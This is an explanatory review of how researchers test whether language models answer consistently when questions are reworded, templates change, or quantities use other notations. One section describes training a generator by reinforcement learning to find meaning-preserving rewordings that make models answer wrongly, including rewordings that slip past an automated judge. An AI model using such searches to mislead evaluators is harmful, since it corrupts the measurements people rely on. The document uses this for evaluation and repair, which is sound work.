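# Measuring whether language models give the same answer when wording or answer format changes

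## What it means for two questions, or two answers, to be the same

Researchers usually measure what a language model knows with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with an answer key. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, but users word their questions in many ways, so some researchers reword benchmark questions and record whether the model's answers change. To count the changes, they first have to decide when two questions, or two answers, count as the same.

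"How many sides does a hexagon have?" and "What is the number of sides of a hexagon?" are the same question because a person asking either wants to know the same thing. Suppose a model, asked several times in one wording or the other, replies "six", "6", "It has 6 sides" and "5". The first three answers agree because they give the same number, and "5" agrees with none of them. If we add an instruction to write the number out as a word, "6" and "It has 6 sides" become wrong answers, even though the number is still correct.

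| Answer | "How many sides does a hexagon have?" | Same question, number to be spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| six | right | right |
| 6 | right | wrong |
| It has 6 sides | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong |

"Six", "6" and a full sentence giving that number are different answer forms, meaning different ways of writing the same answer. The form does not matter for most questions, but it is essential to a few, so which forms are interchangeable depends on the question.

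### The same question

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to ask for exactly the same information as the original. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists some ordinary ways to make one, including swapping a word for a synonym ("bought" for "acquired"), turning an active sentence into a passive one, and moving to a more formal style or another dialect. Two questions can have the same answer without being paraphrases. "How many sides does a hexagon have?" and "How many faces does a cube have?" both have the answer six, but they ask about different shapes. "How many sides does a honeycomb cell have?" is closer to the hexagon question, but answering it also requires knowing that the cells are hexagonal, so a model that gets it wrong may still know that a hexagon has six sides.

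In the partition theory, which linguists use to describe the meaning of questions, a question sorts the ways the world might be into groups, one for each complete answer, and two questions are the same if they sort the possibilities in the same way. Applied strictly, the theory treats too many questions as the same. "How many sides does a hexagon have?" and "What is 7 times 8?" would count as one question, because the answer to each is fixed however the world turns out, so each puts all the possibilities in a single group. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* describes this problem, known as logical omniscience, and the opposite problem, that if sameness depends on notation, a change of syntax alone produces a new question. The paper also makes equivalence depend on what the asker and the answerer both take for granted, so "Where is Rochester?" is a different question in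 Michigan and in New York.

Benchmark builders use a rougher test. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether each candidate paraphrase and the original could be used interchangeably in the same context. The model also checked whether the two ask and imply the same thing, carry the same assumptions, and allow the same answers. The cube question clearly fails this test, and the honeycomb question should fail too, because it assumes something the original does not. A question and all the paraphrases of it that pass make up a phrasing set.

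The template is the instructions and layout around the question, which a researcher can reword without changing the question. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 templates for each benchmark, varying how they worded the instructions, whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and how they requested the response. The template isn't supposed to affect which answer is right, but the instruction to spell out "six" is part of the template, and it makes "6" wrong when it would otherwise be right.

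### The same answer

The reference answer is the answer given in a benchmark's key. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether a response agrees with it.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) describes how human raters made that decision. They saw the question, a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the reference answer and a candidate. They then judged whether the candidate would convey "at least the same information to someone asking this question", with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added. This definition takes the asker into account, as the hexagon table example requires. It is also asymmetric, because a candidate that adds something important can replace the reference, but the reference would leave something out if it replaced the candidate. This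 matters little when one of the answers comes from an answer key. When a researcher compares two responses from the same model, however, neither is the reference, and the verdict may depend on which one the grader reads first.

### Early tests, 2000 to 2021

The problem is older than today's language models. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (Breck, Burger and colleagues, 2000) described Qaviar, a program that marked the output of question-answering systems so that developers did not have to mark it by hand. Qaviar reduced a human-written answer key to its content words, stripped of their endings, and accepted any response that contained enough of them. On 37,927 responses from a 1999 competition, it agreed with the human assessors 93 to 95 percent of the time. But most of those responses were wrong, so a program that rejected every response would also have agreed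 with the assessors most of the time.

In a sample of 990 responses, the researchers attributed 38 errors to Qaviar, 19 of which involved numeric expressions. They wanted "10%", "10 percent" and "ten percent" to count as equal, "ten thirty" to match either $10.30 or 10:30, and 1.39 billion to be accepted where the answer key had 1.4 billion. Other cases called for more strictness. "Virginia", "the United States" and "Earth" are all true answers to where George Washington was born, but only "Virginia" is much use to the person asking. A program that ignores capitals and discards common words such as "in" will also discard "IN", the postal abbreviation for Indiana, which is a correct answer to "Where is South Bend?"

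Part of that wish list has since been written into instructions for a language model. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) used a grading prompt for science problems that accepts 6.69 for 6.7, another name for the same compound, and answers that match once the grader accounts for units.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. One of its tools is the invariance test, which changes the input in a way that should not affect the output and counts how often the output changes anyway. For instance, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program rates the tweet as a complaint. The test requires no answer key because it compares outputs with each other.

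Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two questions are the same. CheckList also tested programs that decide whether two questions are duplicates. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" are not, even though they differ by only one word. A version of BERT, an early language model, scored 91.1 percent on the standard test for this task but failed 98 percent of the before-and-after pairs.

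A year later, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to facts in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their resource, ParaRel, contains 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its first broadcaster. The model should fill in the same network for "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". The researchers measured agreement only on relations with one right answer per subject, because a model that names Albania as a neighbor of Greece in one phrasing and Bulgaria in another is correct both times.

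### Consistency and accuracy

ParaRel distinguished accuracy from consistency. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer agrees with the reference answer. Consistency is giving the same substantive answer across a phrasing set, whether or not that answer is correct. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) calls consistency "self-agreement under paraphrase".

A model that replies "5" to every wording of the hexagon question is perfectly consistent and always wrong. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) gives a similar example across two languages, in which a model answers Marrakesh in English and Marrakesch in German when the correct city is Rabat. Elazar and colleagues built a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation, which made it 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate. By comparison, BERT-large's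 answers to pairs of phrasings matched 61.1 percent of the time. It was right 48.1 percent of the time on the original phrasings but right on every phrasing for only 29.5 percent of the facts, so requiring correct answers across all phrasings lowered its accuracy by nearly two fifths.

The opposite combination, a steady score with unsteady answers, is harder to notice. If a model gets one question right only in wording A and another right only in wording B, its accuracy on the two questions is 50 percent in either wording, even though both answers changed. Faghih and colleagues found something close to this when they tested Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The model scored 16.9 percent both on the original wordings and when each question was scored by its most frequent result across its set of phrasings. Yet for 23.1 percent of the questions,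 the result on the original wording differed from the most frequent one. The researchers marked responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these differences may be between a wrong answer and no answer.

It is less clear how independent consistency and accuracy are. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) reported that they do not correlate, based on a correlation of −0.10 between human ratings of consistency and each of two accuracy measures. That result comes from one small model, and both measures scored accuracy by textual similarity to known answers, which is a crude method. Elazar and colleagues found a connection in BERT-large, which was 65.2 percent consistent on facts that it got right in at least one phrasing and 48.1 percent consistent on facts that it never got right. It seems safest to measure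 both rather than infer one from the other.

### Four reasons why an answer changes

When a model's answer to the hexagon question is marked right for one wording and wrong for the other, researchers call the change a flip. A flip can have four different causes.

The model may really have answered differently, "six" to one wording and "five" to the other. The tests are meant to measure this kind of change, which still occurs in work since ParaRel. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program trained to reword questions in ways that elicit wrong answers. A rewording counts as a failure only if it is judged equivalent to the original question and the model's answer is incorrect. Larger models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but some equivalent rewordings still led them to wrong answers. Because the program is trained to find such rewordings, its failure rates describe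 hard cases, not the rewordings a typical user would produce.

An answer can also change because the paraphrase changed the meaning of the question. If the hexagon question is reworded as "How many equal sides does a hexagon have?", a model that replies "It depends on the hexagon" has answered well, but the results will still show a flip. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 question paraphrases from each of three language models. The check judged 96 percent of those from GPT-OSS 20B equivalent to the original, 78 percent from Qwen3 4B and 62 percent from Gemma 3 27B. At least 94 percent of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so checking only for fluency would have missed most of those that weren't equivalent. Chataigner and colleagues point out that without an equivalence check, it is unclear whether a changed answer reflects the model or a flawed paraphrase.

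The grader may also have misread the form of the answer. If the key has "6" and the grader accepts only identical text, a model that replies "6" to one wording and "six" to the other is marked correct only once, though it gave the same answer both times. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from graders. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across their 12 templates when they scored it by the probability the model assigned to each option. The standard deviation was 0.005 when a language model compared the written responses with the key.

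Probability scoring is sensitive to answer form. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded only the correct options in the ARC-Easy benchmark, choosing for each the version to which the model assigned the highest probability. The accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model rose by about 8 points, though its knowledge had not changed. Consistency scores are also affected by any error in deciding whether two answers agree, as Raj and colleagues note of their own method.

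Grading does not explain all of the differences between templates, though. When people marked a sample of the responses that Hua and colleagues had collected, the verdict still varied across the 12 templates for 27 percent of the questions.

Finally, a model's answer can change even when the wording does not, because language models usually pick each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random. A model can reply "six" on one run and "5" on the next. Researchers who ask each version of a question only once cannot distinguish this run-to-run variation from an effect of wording. Raj and colleagues used the same paraphrases to compare random picking with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece. On one of their measures, OPT-2.7B's consistency was 37.6 out of 100 with greedy decoding and 14.2 with random picking. For GPT-3, a much larger model, the scores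 were 62.2 and 54.0.

Asking several times per wording helps, but a few runs may not be enough. *AlienBench* (2026) had each model describe an alien creature 10 times for each of six prompt wordings, and few pairs of wordings met its criterion for correlated scores. With 10 responses per wording, sampling noise may explain part of that result.

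## Writing paraphrases and checking that they keep the meaning

Researchers can attribute a changed answer to the model only if they know that the reworded question still has the same right answer. Changing a word or two can change the right answer. Suppose a choir of ten people has held its first three rehearsals. Six people came to all three, three came to some of them, and one came to none.

| Question | Right answer | What changed |
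|---|---|---|
| How many members did not attend every rehearsal? | 4 | (original) |
| How many members missed every rehearsal? | 1 | scope |
| How many members will not attend every rehearsal? | not known | tense |
| How many members again did not attend every rehearsal? | no number fits | presupposition |

Scope is how much of a sentence a word such as "not" applies to. The original question covers anyone who was absent at least once, while the version with "missed" covers only people who were absent every time. A presupposition is something that must already be true for a question to make sense. "Again" presupposes that some members had been absent before, which is impossible if these were the choir's first rehearsals.

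Presuppositions are easy to overlook. Wahle's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as two sentences with the same meaning and no words in common. But "stop" implies that the reader is already postponing something, and "avoid" does not. Some paraphrases also depend on context. Wahle notes that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub.

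### A pipeline in four steps

Faghih and colleagues built their phrasing sets from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They first had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question. To get some variety, they added to each request either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, or a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. They also told the model to keep the question's meaning and intent.

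Next, they removed near-copies by dividing the number of words that the paraphrase and the original share by the number of words in the shorter of the two, and keeping only paraphrases that scored below 0.8. If the original is "How many sides does a hexagon have?", then "How many sides does any hexagon have?" shares six of its seven words, an overlap of 0.86, and would be removed. "What is the number of sides of a hexagon?" shares three words with the original, an overlap of 0.43, and would be kept. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used a stricter limit of 0.65 for paraphrases of ordinary sentences.

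Word overlap does not measure meaning. This filter would reject all three altered choir questions, but only because they share so many words with the original. It would accept "What number of singers missed every rehearsal?", which contains the same scope error but has an overlap of 0.29.

The remaining two steps are meant to catch errors like this. In one, GPT-4.1-mini gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether the paraphrase had the same meaning as the original, with nothing added or removed. In the other, a smaller language model checked for entailment.

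One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In an example from Wahle, "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the reverse does not hold because the dog could be a poodle. Two statements that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances, so checking entailment in both directions is much stricter than checking it in one. In the choir example, "Ana missed every rehearsal" entails "Ana did not attend every rehearsal", but the second does not entail the first, because Ana may have missed only one. Checking only whether the first entails the second would not detect the scope error.

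Faghih and colleagues required an entailment score of 0.75 in both directions. The score is the smaller model's confidence that one version entails the other, not a measure of how much meaning the two share. Entailment applies only loosely to questions, because they are neither true nor false. One reasonable interpretation is that one question entails another if any complete answer to the first also answers the second.

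### How many faulty paraphrases get through

Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Their judgments matched the pipeline's for 98.0 percent of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9 percent from SimpleQA, 94.6 percent from MATH-500 and 92.4 percent from GSM8K. Agreement was lower for mathematics, possibly because word problems contain more quantities and conditions that rewording can change.

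Even at 92.4 percent, many phrasing sets could contain a faulty paraphrase, because each set has several paraphrases (8.44 on average for GSM8K). If the other 7.6 percent were all faulty paraphrases that the pipeline had kept, spread at random, about half of the GSM8K sets would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, since the faults are likely to cluster in questions that are hard to reword. A single faulty paraphrase rarely changes the most frequent result in a set, but it can make a consistent model look inconsistent on any measure that counts a set as inconsistent after one disagreement.

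GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it could have missed its own mistakes. The researchers tested this on GSM8K by keeping only paraphrases that a second judge also accepted, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 97.7 percent.

They concluded that their findings still held, and for weaker models this is clearly right. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the share of questions on which GPT-3.5's result for the original wording differed from its most frequent result rose only from 12.70 to 12.77 percent. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share fell from 2.66 to 1.35 percent. That is a difference of only about 13 questions, but the other GPT-4 models also showed declines. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for a good part of the slight instability the pipeline found in strong models on this benchmark.

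Some researchers check paraphrases with a similarity score instead. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied rewordings of the instructions given to model judges. People reviewed the rewordings, and three language models rated their similarity at 79 to 84 percent on average. The researchers also converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compared the embeddings. The average similarity was 0.93 out of 1, although the versions shared relatively few words. Texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when they ask different things, so a high score is weak evidence that two questions are equivalent, and the human review is the more convincing part of the check.

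### Other ways to reword a question

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. They asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks and obtained 264,761 in total. They told it to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, which should prevent some errors of scope. They also told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark where the tested model chooses how an unfinished passage continues, because completing the fragment could supply part of the continuation.

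Asking a model for a general paraphrase changes words and grammar together, so you can't tell which of them affected the answer. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, changed them separately. For the words, they had a Llama model replace terms with synonyms and list every substitution. For the grammar, they used a parser, a program that analyzes sentence structure, to find the subject, object and other parts of each main clause. Fixed rules determined which changes were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and the Llama model then made one of them.

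The model was instructed in the synonym prompt to leave technical terms unchanged, but it sometimes replaced them. In the researchers' own example, a question from MMLU about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, two names of theories were changed. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knows Maslow's work could probably still find the answer, but would have to recognise the theory under a name that nobody uses. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, synonym changes lowered accuracy much more than grammatical changes did, and disguised technical terms may explain some of the difference.

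The grammatical version of the Maslow question is too similar to the original by the standards of the four-step pipeline. It moves the clauses around but keeps almost all of the words, so its overlap with the original is about 0.95, and Faghih and colleagues would have discarded it as a near-copy. Two studies can therefore both report the effect of paraphrasing while testing almost entirely different kinds of rewording.

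Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of changes, which they grouped into four families.

| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word manipulation | typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, missing common words | "How many sdies does a hex agon have?" |
| Prompt padding | spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt | the hexagon question inside five pairs of quotation marks |
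| Prompt augmentation | a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement | "You are a geometry teacher. How many sides does a hexagon have?" |
| Paraphrasing | new words, new grammar or a free rewording | "What is the number of sides of a hexagon?" |

Only the last family consists of paraphrases in the usual sense. The other three are closer to typing errors or template changes, so the researchers needed a criterion that covered all four. They counted a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it.

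This criterion is practical because it is based on what a benchmark scores, but taken literally it is too permissive. "How many faces does a cube have?" would count as a version of the hexagon question. The criterion works for typos and spacing changes, which are unlikely to turn one question into another, but free rewording also needs a check that the subject of the question hasn't changed.

Romanou and colleagues report that GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions and judged that all but five (99.8 percent) kept all the crucial information. One kind of failure involved splitting or changing a phrase such as "greater than", and another involved dropping "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities. The 2,400 questions had been altered only by adding typos, removing common words, merging words or splitting words, so the 99.8 percent figure does not cover the paraphrases.

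That figure may be too high even for the word manipulations. Three people checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94.0 percent of the time. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, nearly all the disagreements must be cases that a person flagged and GPT-5 passed. Judged by people, the share that kept the necessary information was probably closer to 94 percent.

Three people rated the quality of GPT-4o's paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5. These ratings are reassuring but less direct evidence, because a 4 for quality doesn't establish that the right answer is unchanged.

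### Searching for paraphrases that break a model

In all of these studies, the researchers sampled their rewordings, producing them without regard to how the tested model would answer. *Hallucination-R1* instead describes a search for rewordings, for which the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model receives a score for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well.

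In the first stage of training, a rewording scored points if a judge, DeepSeek-V3, found it equivalent to the original, and more points if it differed from the other rewordings of the same question. In the second stage, a rewording also had to make a target model give a wrong answer to a question the model had previously answered correctly. Rewordings that the judge found not equivalent scored zero in both stages.

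The researchers then tried the trained generator on other models. Llama-3.1-8B had answered 247 TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. The trained generator reworded each question once. For 55.06 percent of the questions, the rewording kept the meaning but Llama-3.1-8B answered it incorrectly. With rewordings from the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was 34.01 percent.

Only part of that difference comes from more harmful wording. Judges rated 64.68 percent of the untrained model's rewordings as equivalent, compared with 87.46 percent of the trained generator's, and only equivalent rewordings can count as failures. Dividing each failure rate by the matching equivalence rate gives roughly 53 percent for the untrained model and 63 percent for the trained generator. This is an approximation, because the equivalence rates cover the whole benchmark, but it suggests that about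 half of the gap arose because the trained generator wrote more paraphrases that kept the meaning.

Even the untrained model was prompted to expose the target's weaknesses, and the prompt included suggestions to use double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. So neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary rewording causes an error.

Searching for failures would inflate the failure rate even without such a prompt. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to one in 20 ordinary paraphrases of every question. A researcher who tries one paraphrase per question will see a failure rate of 5 percent. One who tries 20 and counts a question as failed if any paraphrase fails will see a rate of about 64 percent, if the failures are independent. *Hallucination-R1* reports a smaller increase. Among the TruthfulQA questions GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it failed on 6.20 percent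 when given one rewording of each, and on 14.57 percent when a failure on any of five rewordings counted.

A search also tends to find rewordings that the judge wrongly accepts. If a rewording changes the right answer and the judge accepts it, even a good model will be marked wrong, so training rewards the generator for producing such rewordings. In a human check on 100 questions, people accepted 83.00 percent of the generator's rewordings, a somewhat lower share than the judge accepted on the full benchmark.

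A search can show that a harmful wording exists, which is useful to someone trying to fix the model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (trained it further) on the generator's paraphrases paired with correct answers, then tested it on rewordings from DeepSeek-V3. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every equivalent rewording rose from 5.72 to 18.33 percent. The share it answered correctly in at least one rewording fell from 42.03 to 35.96 percent, so the model seems to have become more consistent without learning more facts.

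### Whether the paraphrases are too easy

Sampled paraphrases could instead be easier than the questions people write. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility because their paraphrases usually lowered scores less than typos did, and sometimes improved a model's score. They suggest that a language model may standardise the wording as it paraphrases, or that models may do better on text that a model wrote. Another possible explanation is that models cope well with free rewording.

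The evidence is mixed. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost about five points on the same paraphrases, so they were not easy for every model. The researchers also cite Sun, Shaib and Wallace, who found that performance consistently declined when people had reworded the instructions. But that work concerned templates and doesn't show that a person's version of a question is harder than a model's. A direct test would compare results on the same questions reworded by people and by a language model, with the same meaning check for both sets.

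The variety of paraphrases depends heavily on which model writes them. *Hallucination-R1* gave several models the same prompt and scored how varied their rewordings were. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.71 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent of its rewordings met the paper's threshold for high diversity. DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning 96.41 percent of the time, and about 55 percent of its rewordings met that threshold. A study may therefore find little instability partly because its paraphrasing model changed little of the wording.

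Strict filters may also discard the most varied rewordings, which may be the ones most likely to cause errors. When Faghih and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge on GSM8K, the average number of paraphrases per question fell by 48 percent, from 8.44 to 4.37. The human check suggests that fewer than 10 percent were faulty, so most of the discarded paraphrases were probably fine. GPT-5 discarded only about 14 percent in the same role, so the contents of a phrasing set can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

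However, the extra filtering had little effect on the results. The share of questions on which the original wording's result differed from the most frequent result fell slightly for most models and rose for a few. If the second judge had mainly removed the wordings that caused these disagreements, that share should have fallen sharply. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison leaves out everything the original pipeline had already rejected, and one or two unusual wordings are unlikely to change the most frequent result in a set.

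Faghih and colleagues call their measurements "conservative lower bounds" on instability, since real users vary their wording more than the filtered paraphrases do. This is plausible, but instability in real use could be lower than measured, because any remaining faulty paraphrases raise the measured instability and real users may mostly choose plain wordings that models handle well.

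## Quantities written as words, digits, fractions or other units

Rewriting a quantity is easier to check than paraphrasing a sentence. Three quarters of a liter can be written as 3/4 L, 0.75 L or 750 mL, and arithmetic shows that these are equal, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning changed. If a model's answer changes when only the notation does, the cause is probably the model, the grader or chance.

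This guarantee doesn't cover strings of digits that aren't quantities. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives 911 as an example of digits that can be either a number or a string. When 911 is a phone number, "nine hundred and eleven" is not an equivalent way to write it. Two versions of a problem with the same right answer can also take different amounts of work. A problem that gives lengths in centimeters and asks for meters adds a step and requires knowing that a meter is 100 centimeters, much as the honeycomb question required knowing the shape of the cells.

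### One problem in several notations

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested five kinds of rewriting on 3,600 computer-generated word problems about volumes, lengths and speeds. The program stored every quantity and answer as an exact fraction, so 0.75, 3/4 and 75% had the same stored value and rounding could not make equal quantities look different. The program wrote each problem once in its original notation and then in some of the other notations that suited the problem.

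| Rewriting | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | 12 becomes "twelve" | whole-number multipliers from 2 to 12 |
| Decimal to percentage | 0.25 becomes 25% | proportions between 0 and 1 |
| Decimal to fraction | 0.5 becomes 1/2 | decimals that terminate |
| Digits to scientific notation | 8230 becomes 8.23 × 10³ | whole numbers with three significant digits |
| Larger unit to smaller | 2 m becomes 200 cm | the question still asks for the larger unit |

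Each kind of rewriting produced 1,000 prompts, for a total of 8,600 including the originals. Atta-Duncan ran them on five systems built from four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models: Qwen3.5-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral Small 4, and Qwen3.5-9B at two levels of compression. The Qwen and Mistral models ran with reasoning turned off, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at its low reasoning setting.

### Right answers that the parser could not read

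The prompt required the model to end with a line containing "FINAL:", a number and a unit. A parser then extracted the number, converted the unit and compared the result with the stored answer. It accepted whole numbers, decimals, simple fractions and a computer notation for powers of ten (1.494e4), but it rejected the ordinary form "1.494 x 10^4". The prompt did not include this restriction, and models often answered in scientific notation when the problem used it.

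Under this strict parser, the five systems scored between 0.5 and 34.7 percent on the problems in scientific notation. Atta-Duncan then applied a fixed clean-up to the failed responses and ran the same parser again. The clean-up removed formatting marks such as asterisks, ignored capitalization in "FINAL:", and rewrote "1.494 x 10^4" as 1.494e4. Scores rose to between 88.6 and 99.6 percent, and Mistral Small 4 went from 5 correct answers out of 1,000 to 996. Most of the failures came from the parser, so a reader who saw only the strict score would have wrongly concluded that these models cannot add numbers in scientific notation.

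Most of the remaining failures came from a response limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Qwen3.5-9B reached in 85 responses at one compression level and 110 at the other. Of the responses it finished, 98.6 and 99.6 percent were correct, respectively. The unfinished problems may have been harder, so its score under a higher limit could be lower than these percentages.

### Number words, fractions and converted units

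The clean-up made little difference for the other notations, so the losses on those are better evidence about the models. The table shows how many percentage points each system lost after the clean-up, compared with the same problems in their original notation. Negative numbers are gains.

| System | Words | Percentages | Fractions | Scientific notation | Smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
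| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | −0.4 | 7.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, more compressed | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, less compressed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 11.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 28.1 |

Every system scored between 99.7 and 100 percent on number words. But the test covered only the eleven words from "two" to "twelve", always as a multiplier in one type of problem, with the other quantities left in digits. It did not include longer number phrases such as "three hundred and thirty", so performance on those remains unmeasured here.

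Fractions were harder for every system except GPT-OSS-20B. They also made responses longer, especially for Mistral Small 4, whose median response grew from 12 tokens to 109. The parser requires an exact match in value, so it counts rounded answers as wrong, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

Mistral Small 4 scored only 0.2 points lower with percentages than with decimals, but 86 of its results changed. It solved 44 problems only with decimals and 42 only with percentages. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation. When Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts, one of Mistral's answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925, even with greedy decoding.

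Converted units produced the largest loss. One problem describes a carpenter who cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, and asks for their total length in meters. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3630 centimeters, but answered "3630 meters" instead of dividing by 100 to get 36.3. The parser could read this answer, so a more lenient grader would not have helped.

Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers to converted problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. Atta-Duncan notes that this pattern fits a model that carries the number of small units over into the answer, as happened with the boards. That probably doesn't explain all of the errors, because the units in the study convert by factors of 100 or 1,000, but 96 of the answers were off by a factor of 10, which looks more like a misplaced decimal point.

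Mistral's errors were concentrated in two types of problem. It scored 44.3 percent on multiplying a length and 61.0 percent on taking a proportion of a container's capacity, compared with 98.0 percent on adding volumes and 93.5 percent on subtracting distances. The other systems lost at most 2.6 points on converted units, so the weakness seems limited to Mistral and to certain calculations.

Atta-Duncan also measured how often a system answered a problem correctly in every notation used for it. This rate ranged from 84.8 to 98.1 percent, compared with 96.9 to 99.6 percent for the original notation alone. At most 0.3 percent of problems received the same wrong answer in every notation.

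### Disagreement between notations as a warning

Disagreement between notations might reveal an error when no answer key is available, if a model rarely makes the same mistake in every notation. Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 problems. Each system answered every problem three times, once in the original notation, once with fractions, and once with either converted units or percentages. The final answer was normally the one that at least two responses shared, and any disagreement counted as a warning.

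Across all systems and two sampling settings, the three responses disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the final answer was wrong in only one of them. The other 121 were false alarms, probably because the correct answers from two notations usually outvoted the wrong answer from the third. Comparing responses to the original wording and two ordinary paraphrases gave 15 warnings, all false.

This is weak evidence against the method in general, because the systems made almost no errors on these problems for it to detect. It shows that a model's answers can change with notation even when its majority answer is reliable.

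The study is a single-author preprint, and its problems are synthetic. Three of the five rewritings (words, percentages and scientific notation) each appear in only one type of problem. Real text mixes notations less regularly, and Atta-Duncan did not test how well the results carry over to it.

### Larger numbers in words

Models did much worse, however, when larger numbers were written as words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions with two- and three-digit numbers, both in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). They tested 13 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent with digits, 36.4 percent with English words, 17.9 percent with Spanish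 words and 6.8 percent with Italian words.

The two studies are compatible because they differ in almost everything except the use of number words. Atta-Duncan's models had been trained to follow instructions, the words named small numbers, and the rest of the problem stayed in digits. De Varda and colleagues put the whole calculation into words. They also began each prompt with one solved example in the same format, which would encourage the model to spell out its answer. The drop they found therefore probably combines trouble reading number words with trouble writing them, and possibly some errors in marking spelled-out answers.

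*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) replaced the numbers in a small model's worked solutions with English words, and accuracy fell by only 2.4 percent over 335 problems. The errors were concentrated where the solution spelled out the final answer, so number words in the intermediate steps seem to have done little harm.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of the embedding models used to compute similarity scores. The test used questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and checked whether an answer mentioning a 20 percent stake was closer to the question than one mentioning 5 percent. On average, the right answer was closer only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the models did slightly better with numbers written as words ("twenty-four") than as digits ("24"), but their accuracy was low either way. An embedding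 score is therefore a poor way to check that a paraphrase has kept the original's quantities.

### Other scripts and separators

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote the digits in 336 arithmetic expressions using 20 other scripts, including Devanagari (used for Hindi), Thai and Chinese. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Average performance on the other scripts fell by roughly 66 to 87 percent, depending on the model.

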